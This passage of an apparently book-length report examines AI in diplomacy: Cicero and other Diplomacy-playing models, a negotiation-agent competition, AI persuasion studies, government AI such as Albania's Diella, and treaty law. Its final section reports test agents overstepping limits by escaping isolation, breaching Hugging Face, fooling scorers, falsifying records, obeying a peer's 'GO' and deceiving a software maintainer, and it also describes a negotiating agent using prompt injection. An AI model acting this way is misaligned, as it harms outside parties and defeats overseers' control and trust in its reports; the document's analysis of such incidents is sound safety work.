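People suspected lies from Cicero twice as often as from each other, although it broke fewer commitments than they did. They were poor judges of honesty in general, and detected only five of the 45 deliberate lies they told each other. They told Cicero 273, and even after allowing for the larger number of messages they sent it, they lied to it more than twice as often as to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that they did so because they didn't expect a program to hold a grudge.

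The figures for broken commitments are rough. About half the cases the detection software flagged were false positives, and it missed general promises such as an agreement to form an alliance. Still, the figures provide no evidence that Cicero was more dishonest than the people it played. The greater concern for real diplomacy is that its planner would break a promise for a small gain.

### Tactics and persuasion

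The last row of the table suggests that Cicero's messages were not its main strength. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured persuasion by asking human players to enter their planned orders before the talks began, then counting how often they made a suggested move that was not in the original plan. People persuaded each other about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them.

Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of it filled 59 per cent of the places, so they would have won about 14 games by chance. Cicero averaged more centres than the human players with each of the seven countries, and the gap was widest with Austria, at 7.9 to 1.0.

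In another 180 games, all seven players were copies of Cicero, but only three could send messages. In some games those three could discuss only game moves, and in others they sent random messages from old games. The copies that could discuss moves gained about 0.2 centres more than those that sent random messages, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. But copies of the same program may have less to discuss because they plan in the same way.

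Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, saw similar tactical strength in Diplodocus, Meta's program for the version of Diplomacy without messages. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), he recalls that it once entered an Austrian home centre early in the game. Experienced players would often treat that as an act of war, but Diplodocus still finished in an extremely strong position. He also observed that Cicero learned to exploit features of the communication phase, so its messages probably had some strategic use.

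Players became good at identifying Cicero as the games went on, and may have rejected its suggestions because they came from a machine, which would also help explain the low rate of persuasion. Players in Meta's league had not been warned that they might face a machine. The later games therefore show that Cicero could win without being very persuasive, but not that its messages were useless in 2022. If its advantage lay mostly in choosing plans, a negotiating team would gain more from using it as an adviser than as an envoy.

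### Language models without special training

Cicero needed a large collection of human games and a planner built for Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that lets an ordinary language model play the full game, including its messages, without special training. A model with 24 billion parameters could complete matches, and larger models did best. The paper measures whether the models could play at all and how they compared with each other, a lower standard than beating experienced people. It also cites a 2024 test on other strategy games in which GPT-4 sometimes did worse than random play, so the results are still a considerable advance.

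In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) further trained a language model on a small amount of Diplomacy data. A player has to give orders to many units at once, and ten units with ten possible orders each allow ten billion combinations. DipLLM decides one unit at a time, which would leave ten choices at each step. Xu and colleagues report that it outperformed Cicero with 1.5 per cent of the training data Cicero required. Their method improves the choice of orders, so the result is another gain in tactics and not evidence of better negotiation.

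### A version that rewards peace

Standard Diplomacy rewards conquest, so a program that plays it well has learned to take territory. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), by Mukobi and colleagues, changes the scoring so that each year players earn one point for each supply centre they do not use to maintain a military unit. A player with six centres and two units, for example, earns four points. Everyone can do well by disarming together, but a disarmed player is easy to attack.

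The researchers measured how well the players did as a group and what happened when some tried to exploit others. According to Aoki, agents based on models such as GPT-4 achieved high welfare by disarming and cooperating but were vulnerable to players who defected. More communication was associated with higher welfare.

In Payne's crisis games, by contrast, the models never made a concession, and the rules mostly punished concessions. A government that wants a peaceful negotiator therefore has to consider what its agent gains from peace. The defections in Welfare Diplomacy show that rewarding peace is not enough. An agent also has to notice when the other side is rearming and respond in time, without treating every new unit as the start of an attack.

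### A competition between negotiating agents

Commercial negotiations provide more data than games of Diplomacy because they are short and their results are easy to score. In 2022 Walmart began using an automated system to renegotiate supplier contracts. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents used the same small language model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came mainly from the instructions.

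The agents held about 120,000 negotiations with each other. In one scenario they bargained over the price of a chair, where one side's gain was the other's loss. In the others, a landlord negotiated with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate. These covered several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on the issues that mattered less to them. The organisers measured how much an agent won for itself, how much the two sides gained together, how the other side felt about the negotiation, and how many turns it took.

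Friendly, sympathetic agents reached more deals than colder agents. In the negotiations over several issues, this gave them better results overall, although they got less from each deal. For example, a hypothetical agent that averages 50 points per deal and reaches a deal 80 per cent of the time earns 40 points per negotiation, while one that averages 60 points but reaches a deal only 60 per cent of the time earns 36. When dominant agents reached a deal, they won more for themselves, but the joint gain was smaller.

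The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made opposing models reveal their bargaining positions. It then pressed for better terms. The other agents rated it among the worst 4 per cent of negotiating partners, which kept it from winning the competition.

The agent with the best combined results prepared at length before each negotiation. Its instructions were to rank its goals, set a point at which it would walk away, and consider what the other side might want. They also included protection against attempts to extract its strategy. The agent reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and did very well on joint gain, its own gain and the other side's satisfaction.

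Prompt injection would be a serious risk in diplomacy. A foreign government could insert a command in a draft that makes an AI agent reveal its confidential instructions. A human envoy may give away a secret through carelessness or bribery, but is not normally vulnerable to this kind of attack. The safest protection is to withhold the most sensitive negotiating limits from the agent. It would then have to ask a person whether an offer was acceptable, which would slow it down somewhat.

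### AI against expert persuaders

Cicero's low rate of persuasion is a poor guide to what newer models can do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) reports four experiments comparing leading language models with several groups of people. The analysis covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. They weren't told which they had talked to. Discussing the policy with an AI shifted opinions about 13 points more than chatting about something non-political did.

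| Human persuaders | Average shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. Many later trained for another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. Their average shift rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant, and AI remained about four points ahead.

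AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to similar lengths and speeds, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

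The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and canvassers by 6.6 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on opinions had mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. Humans' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. This fading matters more in treaty talks that last for years than before a vote the next day.

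These results are strong evidence about persuasion by text, but negotiation is different. The participants were strangers with little at stake, whereas a diplomat has instructions, colleagues to consult and a professional reason to disagree. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators might do better than the people they tested, and that meeting face to face might change the result. AI's advantage could still help a state win over foreign voters or legislators. It might also help against a small delegation that has no time to check dozens of claims, unless that delegation has its own AI to do so.

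### What the games leave out

Supply centres keep the same value throughout a game of Diplomacy, and the MIT agents bargained within fixed scenarios, but governments often work out what they want during the talks. A government might start negotiating fishing rights to get a larger catch, then decide after an election that it cares more about jobs at one port. An agent with the original instructions would keep bargaining skilfully for a larger catch. It needs a way to recognise that its instructions may be out of date, and somebody with the authority to change them.

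A Diplomacy player can agree to a deal alone, but a real negotiator also has to bargain with people at home. President Woodrow Wilson signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, for example, but the US Senate refused to approve it. An AI agent that wins every point may produce a treaty that the other government cannot get through its parliament, so a result that scores highly in a game could be a failure in practice.

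**Long relationships.** The MIT negotiations were single encounters. Cicero's league was anonymous and its games ended on a known date, so a player who betrayed an ally on the last turn had nothing to fear from that ally afterwards. States deal with each other for decades, on trade, borders and security at the same time, so a reputation for keeping promises is worth much more to them than to a player in the final year of a game. People's readiness to lie to Cicero also suggests that an AI envoy would need to remember how others had treated it and be able to respond.

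**Responsibility for a broken promise.** The rules of Diplomacy allow players to break promises without explaining why. Suppose a government's AI agent promises that the government's forces will stop firing at 6 a.m. At 5:50, the agent calculates that another hour of fighting would improve the government's position, and it changes the plan. The other side will blame the government, whether or not the promise was legally binding, even though no official decided to break it.

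Cicero's filters checked each message against its plan, but apart from the small bonus for consistency, nothing checked its later orders against its messages. A foreign ministry could add such a check by recording every promise its agent makes and requiring a named official to approve any action that would break one. The government could still break its word, but that official would have made the decision and could answer for it.

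## AI in foreign ministries and public office

No foreign ministry is known to have used a program like Cicero to negotiate a treaty. Ministries use AI mainly for the paperwork around talks, and people still do the negotiating. Two governments have gone further, at least in name. In 2025, Albania presented a virtual "minister" and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI adviser to its cabinet.

### What diplomats use AI for

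*AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) reports that diplomats use AI tools in their everyday work to summarise documents, translate, take meeting notes, check facts, and draft speeches and bilateral agreements. Slunkin, a former diplomat, gives two examples from foreign ministries. In Britain, a language model drafts replies to routine emails from citizens abroad about lost passports or marriage documents, and an officer approves or edits each reply. In 2024, Ukraine's ministry introduced Victoria Shi, a spokesperson with an AI-generated face and voice who delivers statements on help for citizens abroad. The ministry said at the launch that people would write and check these statements.

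There is little evidence of how well such tools work. Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, had ChatGPT write his talking points for a meeting in 2023 and found them close enough to his department's version "to be scary", but this was one person's impression of one text. Robyn Scott, whose company Apolitical trains public servants, told a panel in February 2026 that most government AI pilots lack systematic evaluation. In a survey of 5,000 public servants, over 90 per cent saw great potential in AI, but only 26 per cent said they understood their country's ethical rules for it.

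AI translations still need checking. Slunkin expects AI to replace many translators within a few years, although rarer languages still need closer oversight. Diplomatic wording is also difficult to translate. In Pérez-Hernández's *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, a serving diplomat explains that "took note of" is neutral in a resolution, while "welcomed" implies endorsement. A translation that replaced the first with the second would read well but misstate the country's position.

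Much of the writing about AI in diplomacy still describes proposals. Pérez-Hernández wants AI agents to follow several committees at once, deliver a briefing at 7 a.m. and warn diplomats when a draft contradicts a statement from two months earlier. The agents would also preserve knowledge that ministries lose when diplomats change posts every three or four years. He thinks a delegation of three could then do work that used to require fifteen. This figure is an estimate, as he has built simulated embassies but calls these efforts early and imperfect.

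He and Slunkin also propose that delegations rehearse a new clause before offering it, by trying it on AI agents trained on other countries' past positions and votes to see which phrases cause objections. Slunkin imagines a later version reporting that a certain package of offers makes a deal 34 per cent more likely. Such a figure would describe the simulation, and nobody could check it against the real country because that country faces each proposal only once.

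Rehearsal could also change how governments behave. The Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy* (2024) suggests that leaders who expect rivals to simulate them may restrict access to their data, plant misleading information or act unpredictably on purpose. The simulations would then become less accurate as governments came to rely on them.

### MOVE 37 and the UNESCO comments

MOVE 37 is a project at Harvard's Belfer Center that develops AI tools for diplomatic negotiation and ways to evaluate them. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) reports on the panel in India where Scott spoke and the team presented its plans. The researchers divide a negotiation into four repeating phases: research, analysis, strategy and execution. In their proposal, people would keep the authority to decide and would be supported by agents that find and check sources,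 software that tracks each party's position, and live transcription and translation.

Slavina Ancheva, one of the researchers, asked the audience to imagine talks with ten agenda items and seven counterparts. If each item had only three possible outcomes, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, packages. No delegation can compare them all by hand, but software can once someone has decided how much each outcome is worth.

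During the pandemic, 193 countries worked on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and UNESCO's staff had to process 55,000 comments. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, said AI could have helped to map countries' positions and keep a record of what each had traditionally argued. She was describing a hypothetical use, so the case is not evidence that the method works.

Software would match each comment to a paragraph of the draft, identify the change it asked for and group it with similar requests. At two minutes per comment, a person would need about 1,830 hours, or 46 working weeks, to process 55,000 comments. A model could finish far sooner, but if it misfiled 2 per cent, 1,100 comments would be in the wrong place, perhaps including a small country's only serious objection. Letting each delegation check the summary of its own position would catch many of these errors.

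Deciding what to do with the sorted comments is harder. Charlie Posniak, another MOVE 37 researcher, pointed out that parties misrepresent what they want, that their positions change as others move, and that success is hard to define when many parties are involved. A government may demand that a paragraph be deleted only so it can later drop the demand in exchange for something else. Software that records the demand correctly could still mislead a negotiator about its importance. Ramos added that models trained on too few languages may favour individual welfare over communal ideas such as the African philosophy of Ubuntu.

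### Whether a machine can represent a state

The law of treaties assumes that people represent states. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, full powers are a document in which a state designates "a person or persons" to act for it. Article 7 sets out who can adopt a treaty's text or commit the state to it:

- Anyone who produces appropriate full powers can do so.
- So can a person whom the states concerned evidently intended to treat as a representative without them.
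- Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers need no full powers for any act in concluding a treaty.
- An ambassador needs none to adopt the text of a treaty with the host country, but does need them to sign for the state in a way that binds it.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties doesn't define "person", so a government could try to issue full powers to an AI agent, but other governments would have no obligation to accept them. A simpler legal route would treat the agent as a tool. Article 11 lets states express consent by any means they agree on, so two governments could agree that messages between their agents would adjust a fishing quota within a fixed range. Authorised people would have consented in advance to changes within that range, and the agents would act under that delegated authority.

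An AI ambassador would fit the law even less well. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires the host country's agreement to a new head of mission, lets the host declare any diplomat unwelcome, and protects diplomats from arrest. Expulsion and arrest mean little for software that can run in several countries at once. The convention also protects a mission's archives and documents wherever they are. This might cover an AI agent's files and memory, in which case the agent would be protected as embassy property rather than as a diplomat.

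### When an agent accepts an unapproved clause

Suppose a minister authorises an AI agent to offer a cut of up to 10 per cent in the national fishing catch, but the agent tells the other side that it accepts 20 per cent in exchange for access to a port. Under Article 8 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an act by an unauthorised person has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. An AI agent might not count as a "person", but the result should be the same, since nobody with authority has consented.

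| What happens next | Does the clause bind the state? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The government rejects the clause at once | No | No authorised person consented |
| The government starts to apply it | Possibly | Its conduct may count as confirmation |
| The minister signs the final treaty without noticing it | Yes, once the treaty takes effect | A foreign minister can commit the state |
| Both governments had agreed that their agents' messages would bind them | Probably | The other side did not know about the 10 per cent limit |

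Human envoys can also exceed their authority. In 1951 a delegate signed a convention on the names of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, although he apparently had authority only from Norway. Later ratification settled the matter. Many treaties bind a state only after ratification, which gives its government another chance to find clauses it did not want.

The last row depends on Article 47. If a state limits its representative's authority to consent to a treaty, it can't use a breach of that limit to escape the treaty unless it told the other side of the limit beforehand. A government that wanted this protection would have to reveal what its agent could agree to, which would weaken its bargaining position.

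The most realistic danger is probably that a minister signs an agreement without reading it. A 300-page agreement may reach the minister with a short summary written by the same AI that accepted its terms. Under Article 48 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can plead error only about a fact or situation it relied on, and not if its own conduct contributed to the mistake, so careless reading is a weak ground for escaping the agreement. If the other government hid commands in a draft to manipulate the AI, the state might be able to invoke Article 49, which covers fraud, but it would need proof.

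A legal way out doesn't remove the political damage. The other government now knows that a system trained or instructed by the ministry treated 20 per cent as acceptable, and may refuse to settle for less. It may also stop trusting the agent's offers, including those the minister has approved.

### The case for machine negotiators and mediators

AI systems have an advantage in long negotiations because they can discuss the same paragraph dozens of times without tiring and have no travel plans that might push them to concede. They can also follow many parties at once, which would help small states that can't send experts to every committee. An AI mediator would have no career to advance and no personal quarrel with either side.

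An AI mediator could help two countries negotiate when neither wants to reveal its limit to the other. Suppose an upstream country could release at most 45 units of river water and a downstream country needs at least 40. The mediator could receive both figures in confidence, see that a deal is possible and propose the midpoint, 42.5.

But each country can gain by lying. If the downstream country claims to need 44, the midpoint rises to 44.5. If the upstream country also lies and says it can release only 41, the stated limits don't overlap and the talks fail. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved more generally that when two parties have private limits and may or may not have room for a deal, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. A mediator might still infer the true limits from other evidence, such as rainfall and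 crop data, but the countries would then have a reason to hide that evidence too.

An AI mediator can be biased even if it has no personal stake. Its developer has interests, and in tests, language models' recommendations changed depending on which country was named. Each party would need to inspect the mediator or run its own copy. If only rich countries had the best negotiating tools, AI could also widen the advantage that large delegations already have.

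### The case against them

Pérez-Hernández thinks that political judgement and trust must stay with people. He argues that an AI agent can report what every delegation said but not what the delegations meant or left unsaid, and that trust grows through years of personal contact. His point about judgement is strong today, but the difference between people and AI is one of degree. Human diplomats also misread each other, and a system that stores every earlier draft may detect a change of wording that they miss.

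The trust placed in a human envoy is harder to replace, because the envoy has something to lose. An ambassador who vouches for a ceasefire risks a reputation built over decades, and can warn the other side by resigning in public if the government prepares to break it. An AI system loses nothing by giving a false assurance, and its government can replace it overnight with a new version with no record. The other side could still hold the government to its promise, but would have no individual whose conduct gave an early sign of bad faith.

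An AI agent that knows a government's final offer becomes a target for spies, hackers and prompt injection. The company that supplies the model may also be able to see confidential material, or may be subject to another country's courts. Governments could run models on their own closed systems, which reduces the risks from the supplier more than the risk of attack.

Even using AI to prepare for talks may have a drawback. Pérez-Hernández warns that if every delegation uses similar tools, their arguments and wording may converge, and the talks could lose some of the differences that lead to compromises. For now, the case for using AI is strongest where the talks are technical, the permitted range is narrow and an official can correct a mistake before anyone signs.

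### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the Albanian government's website for public services. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister that would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Its title is Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, but the legal documents gave it a much smaller role than the title suggests. A presidential decree of 12 September appointed Rama and made him responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. A second decree, on 15 September, appointed the cabinet and mentioned Diella only as one of Rama's responsibilities.

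DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Diella was missing from the list of ministers and that Albania's constitution requires a cabinet member to be a natural person who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. When journalists asked whether the role was constitutional, President Bajram Begaj avoided calling it a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). Diella's video address to parliament on 18 September nonetheless included the words "I may not be human, but I am constitutional."

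Rama's promises for Diella are much clearer than its actual role in decisions. The IT specialist Besmir Semanaj told DW in October 2025 and again in February 2026 that there was no public sign of an autonomous decision-maker. The government's description, reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, credits Diella with 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and says that 36,000 documents carry its digital seal. These figures come from its work as an assistant and don't show that it awards contracts, since the seal only shows where a document came from.

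Even a capable system would remove only some opportunities for corruption. Suppose an official writes a road tender that requires ten years' experience in one district, and only a friend's company qualifies. Software that scores the bids correctly will choose that company. European Western Balkans (2025) warns that patronage could work even better behind an appearance of transparency, because the government controls the data and no independent body examines the system.

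*World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that in December 2025 a court ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials of the agency that runs Diella. Prosecutors were investigating alleged irregularities in the agency's technology tenders. The investigation does not show that anyone misused Diella, but using an AI system does not remove the risk of bribery, because the people who maintain it can still be bribed.

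In a separate case, the actor Anila Bisha sued over the use of her face and voice for Diella as minister. She had agreed to lend them to the website assistant for a year. She asked for €1 million and for a ban on the avatar until the court decided the case. NOA's *Kërkoi 1 milion USD nga 'Diella' për përdorim imazhi* (2026) reports that the administrative court refused to suspend the avatar on 23 February 2026 and that the judge also refused damages, but Radio Nacional's *Ankesa për Diellan, Gjykata rrëzon kërkesën e aktores Anila Bisha* mentions only the refusal to suspend.

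### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It held that the provisions concerned only the prime minister and set no general rules, so it could not review them as it would a law. It also held that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers.

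The court left the government's decrees in force but did not rule that an AI system can be a minister. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the court described Diella as a platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently. The decrees did not make Diella a member of the cabinet. The court added that technology cannot create, extend or transfer a public power, and that the official who holds a power remains responsible for anything done with AI. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

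Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court also called for a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend a system if somebody may have manipulated its data. The responsible official therefore can't blame the virtual minister if an AI recommendation leads to an unlawful contract. Responsibility is clearer here than in targeting, where command responsibility may fail because no subordinate committed a crime.

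The planned use of AI in procurement still seems mostly not to have started. In *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated notice from the Media and Information Agency, the economy minister sets a target of autumn of the following year for bringing AI into the process. By 17 November 2026 Rama had announced a second system, Gjoni, to work with Diella on procurement. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually. That promise is more useful than a promise of incorruptibility, provided that losing bidders can see the criteria and scores as well as the result.

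### The Emirati cabinet adviser

In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates' prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an "advisory member" of the cabinet, a second ministerial council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies from January 2026. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle* describes the system's role as analysing decisions as they are made and giving technical advice. *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, from the trade newsletter Middle East AI News, reports that the system took up these roles in January but does not describe any decision it influenced.

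In September 2026 the UAE cabinet approved a Cabinet AI Advisor made up of 32 specialised assistants. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal, compare it with what other countries do and make recommendations. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system links new topics to past cabinet decisions and monitors how ministries carry out decisions.

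| | Albania's Diella | UAE's cabinet systems |
|---|---|---|
| Formal basis | Presidential decrees that make the prime minister responsible | Prime minister's announcement, then cabinet approval |
| Announced role | Oversee public procurement | Advise the cabinet and monitor decisions |
| Known work | Website assistant; planned use in procurement | Analysis and recommendations |
| Who answers | The official with the legal power | Ministers, according to Emirati experts |

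An AI adviser to a cabinet could shape policy without having a vote. A minister with 40 items to read before a meeting may look only at the recommendation, much as an officer may approve a target from a short summary. *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, says the recommendations draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources", so whoever approves those sources can influence every recommendation. The adviser also monitors the results of decisions it helped shape, so an independent auditor would need access to the original data.

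According to WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), Emirati specialists in a government training programme said the AI adviser would not replace ministers' judgement or accountability. One called for clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability as the adviser's role grows.

Those rules matter because the same cabinet meeting approved a further system to issue cabinet decisions "within a governed framework, supported by agentic AI technologies". The AI only prepares decisions if a minister must approve each one, but if it can issue routine decisions by itself, it has delegated authority, even though its title is adviser. The government's wider plan suggests that it will delegate more. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026) describes a target of moving half of government work to AI agents within two years, for "more autonomous execution and decision-making".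 A public list of the decisions that need a minister's signature would show how much authority the cabinet has delegated.

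## Agents that exceed their orders and forces that obey one person

The United Arab Emirates' plan to move half of its government's work to AI agents depends on the agents staying within the limits ministers set. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and at a British government institute broke out of the limits set for them. Perfectly obedient machines would also be dangerous, because a leader with enough of them could seize power without help from soldiers or officials.

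### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent got a program with a particular weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone, cut off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

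Some of the agents found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test used a shared message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of those involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

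The agents developed something like a chain of command without direction from any person. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a second agent with the same task and a larger computing budget. OpenAI had given the second agent no authority over the others, but it sent out hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. When the investigators traced 30 agents chosen at random, they found that nine had received work that originated with the second agent.

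### What drove the agents

Many of the agents had an impossible task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer one worked, the more likely it was to look for a way around the rules.

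Within hours, agents had found a way to produce the flags without using the intended weakness. They had also read the published description of the test and concluded that a scorer would check how they got their answers, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so their attack on another company did not raise their score.

In both reports' accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, but the reports differ on the main motive. OpenAI emphasises agents looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model sorted the agents into these groups, and the investigators had no time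 to check the sorting closely.

Many of the agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its task but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it treated that post as authorisation. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing soon took part.

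A few agents declined, and one vetoed another agent's plan to email the owner of a private dataset, so the other agent dropped it. But none tried to alert a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six in which an agent considered it.

People also missed chances to stop the agents. OpenAI reports that an internal team noticed message-board activity in late May, and that on 27 June on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop a test run in which agents were misusing the same internal service. The company did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face breach until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

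### British tests and a cancelled release

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by seven models. In ten runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

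In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was alert.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and nobody had told them not to deceive outsiders. Some had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by legitimate means, but others misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI could not determine when the agents understood that their targets were real.

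Clearer limits might have prevented some of this, but later tests suggest they would not have been enough. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, in simulated exercises without its standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it carried on after reading that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. Its reasons included that the action was harmless or that no rule expressly forbade it. The model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation, but AISI still counted the behaviour as a failure to follow instructions.

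On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it also misreported what it had done. It had become less likely to give up on a difficult task, and Jain described the balance between persistence and staying in scope as hard to find (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

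### What this means for a military agent

None of these agents was doing military work, and there are good reasons not to apply the percentages to agents that are. The tests asked models to break into things, often set tasks without a legitimate solution, and ran without the usual protections. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses with its public models, the tested models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI also had not applied its system for monitoring models' written reasoning to this test. It estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

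An army could use some of these protections, but a unit that attacks enemy networks can't use a model that refuses to do so. It would have to remove some of the same filters that OpenAI and AISI removed. The US Army's Task Force Lexington has people check its agents' work every day, which is a better safeguard for this purpose, though checking becomes harder as the number of agents grows.

Impossible tasks are also common in war. Suppose a commander orders an agent to use six drones to cut an enemy supply railway by dawn, but the drones can't reach it. An agent as persistent as those in the OpenAI test might instead disable a civilian power station that the railway depends on. It would still be pursuing the commander's goal, but by means that the commander had ruled out or never considered.

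The agent that accepted a "GO" from a stranger is perhaps the most worrying case for an army, because an enemy could send the same message. Late in the Hugging Face incident, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages digitally. A signature showed that a message came from the same agent as earlier ones, but not that the agent had any right to give orders, and a military agent would have to check both.

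An agent would also need a record of what it saw and did that it could not alter. Agents falsified part of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators studied. These were small, obvious attempts to fool the scorer, not people. But if an agent struck the wrong building, a court would need to know what the agent had seen and done.

An agent that cannot complete its task within its limits might select a target outside them. The same fault does more harm as the agent's authority grows.

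| The agent's authority | Result | Who could still prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | A plan includes a forbidden target | The officer who reads the plan |
| Acts within limits | A drone attacks the target | A supervisor who notices in time |
| Commands 50 other agents | Fifty drones attack such targets | A supervisor, or the other agents if they refuse |

Supervisors may be too slow in the second and third cases. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. That delay did little damage in a laboratory, but an armed drone could finish its attack in far less time.

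### The people a coup needs

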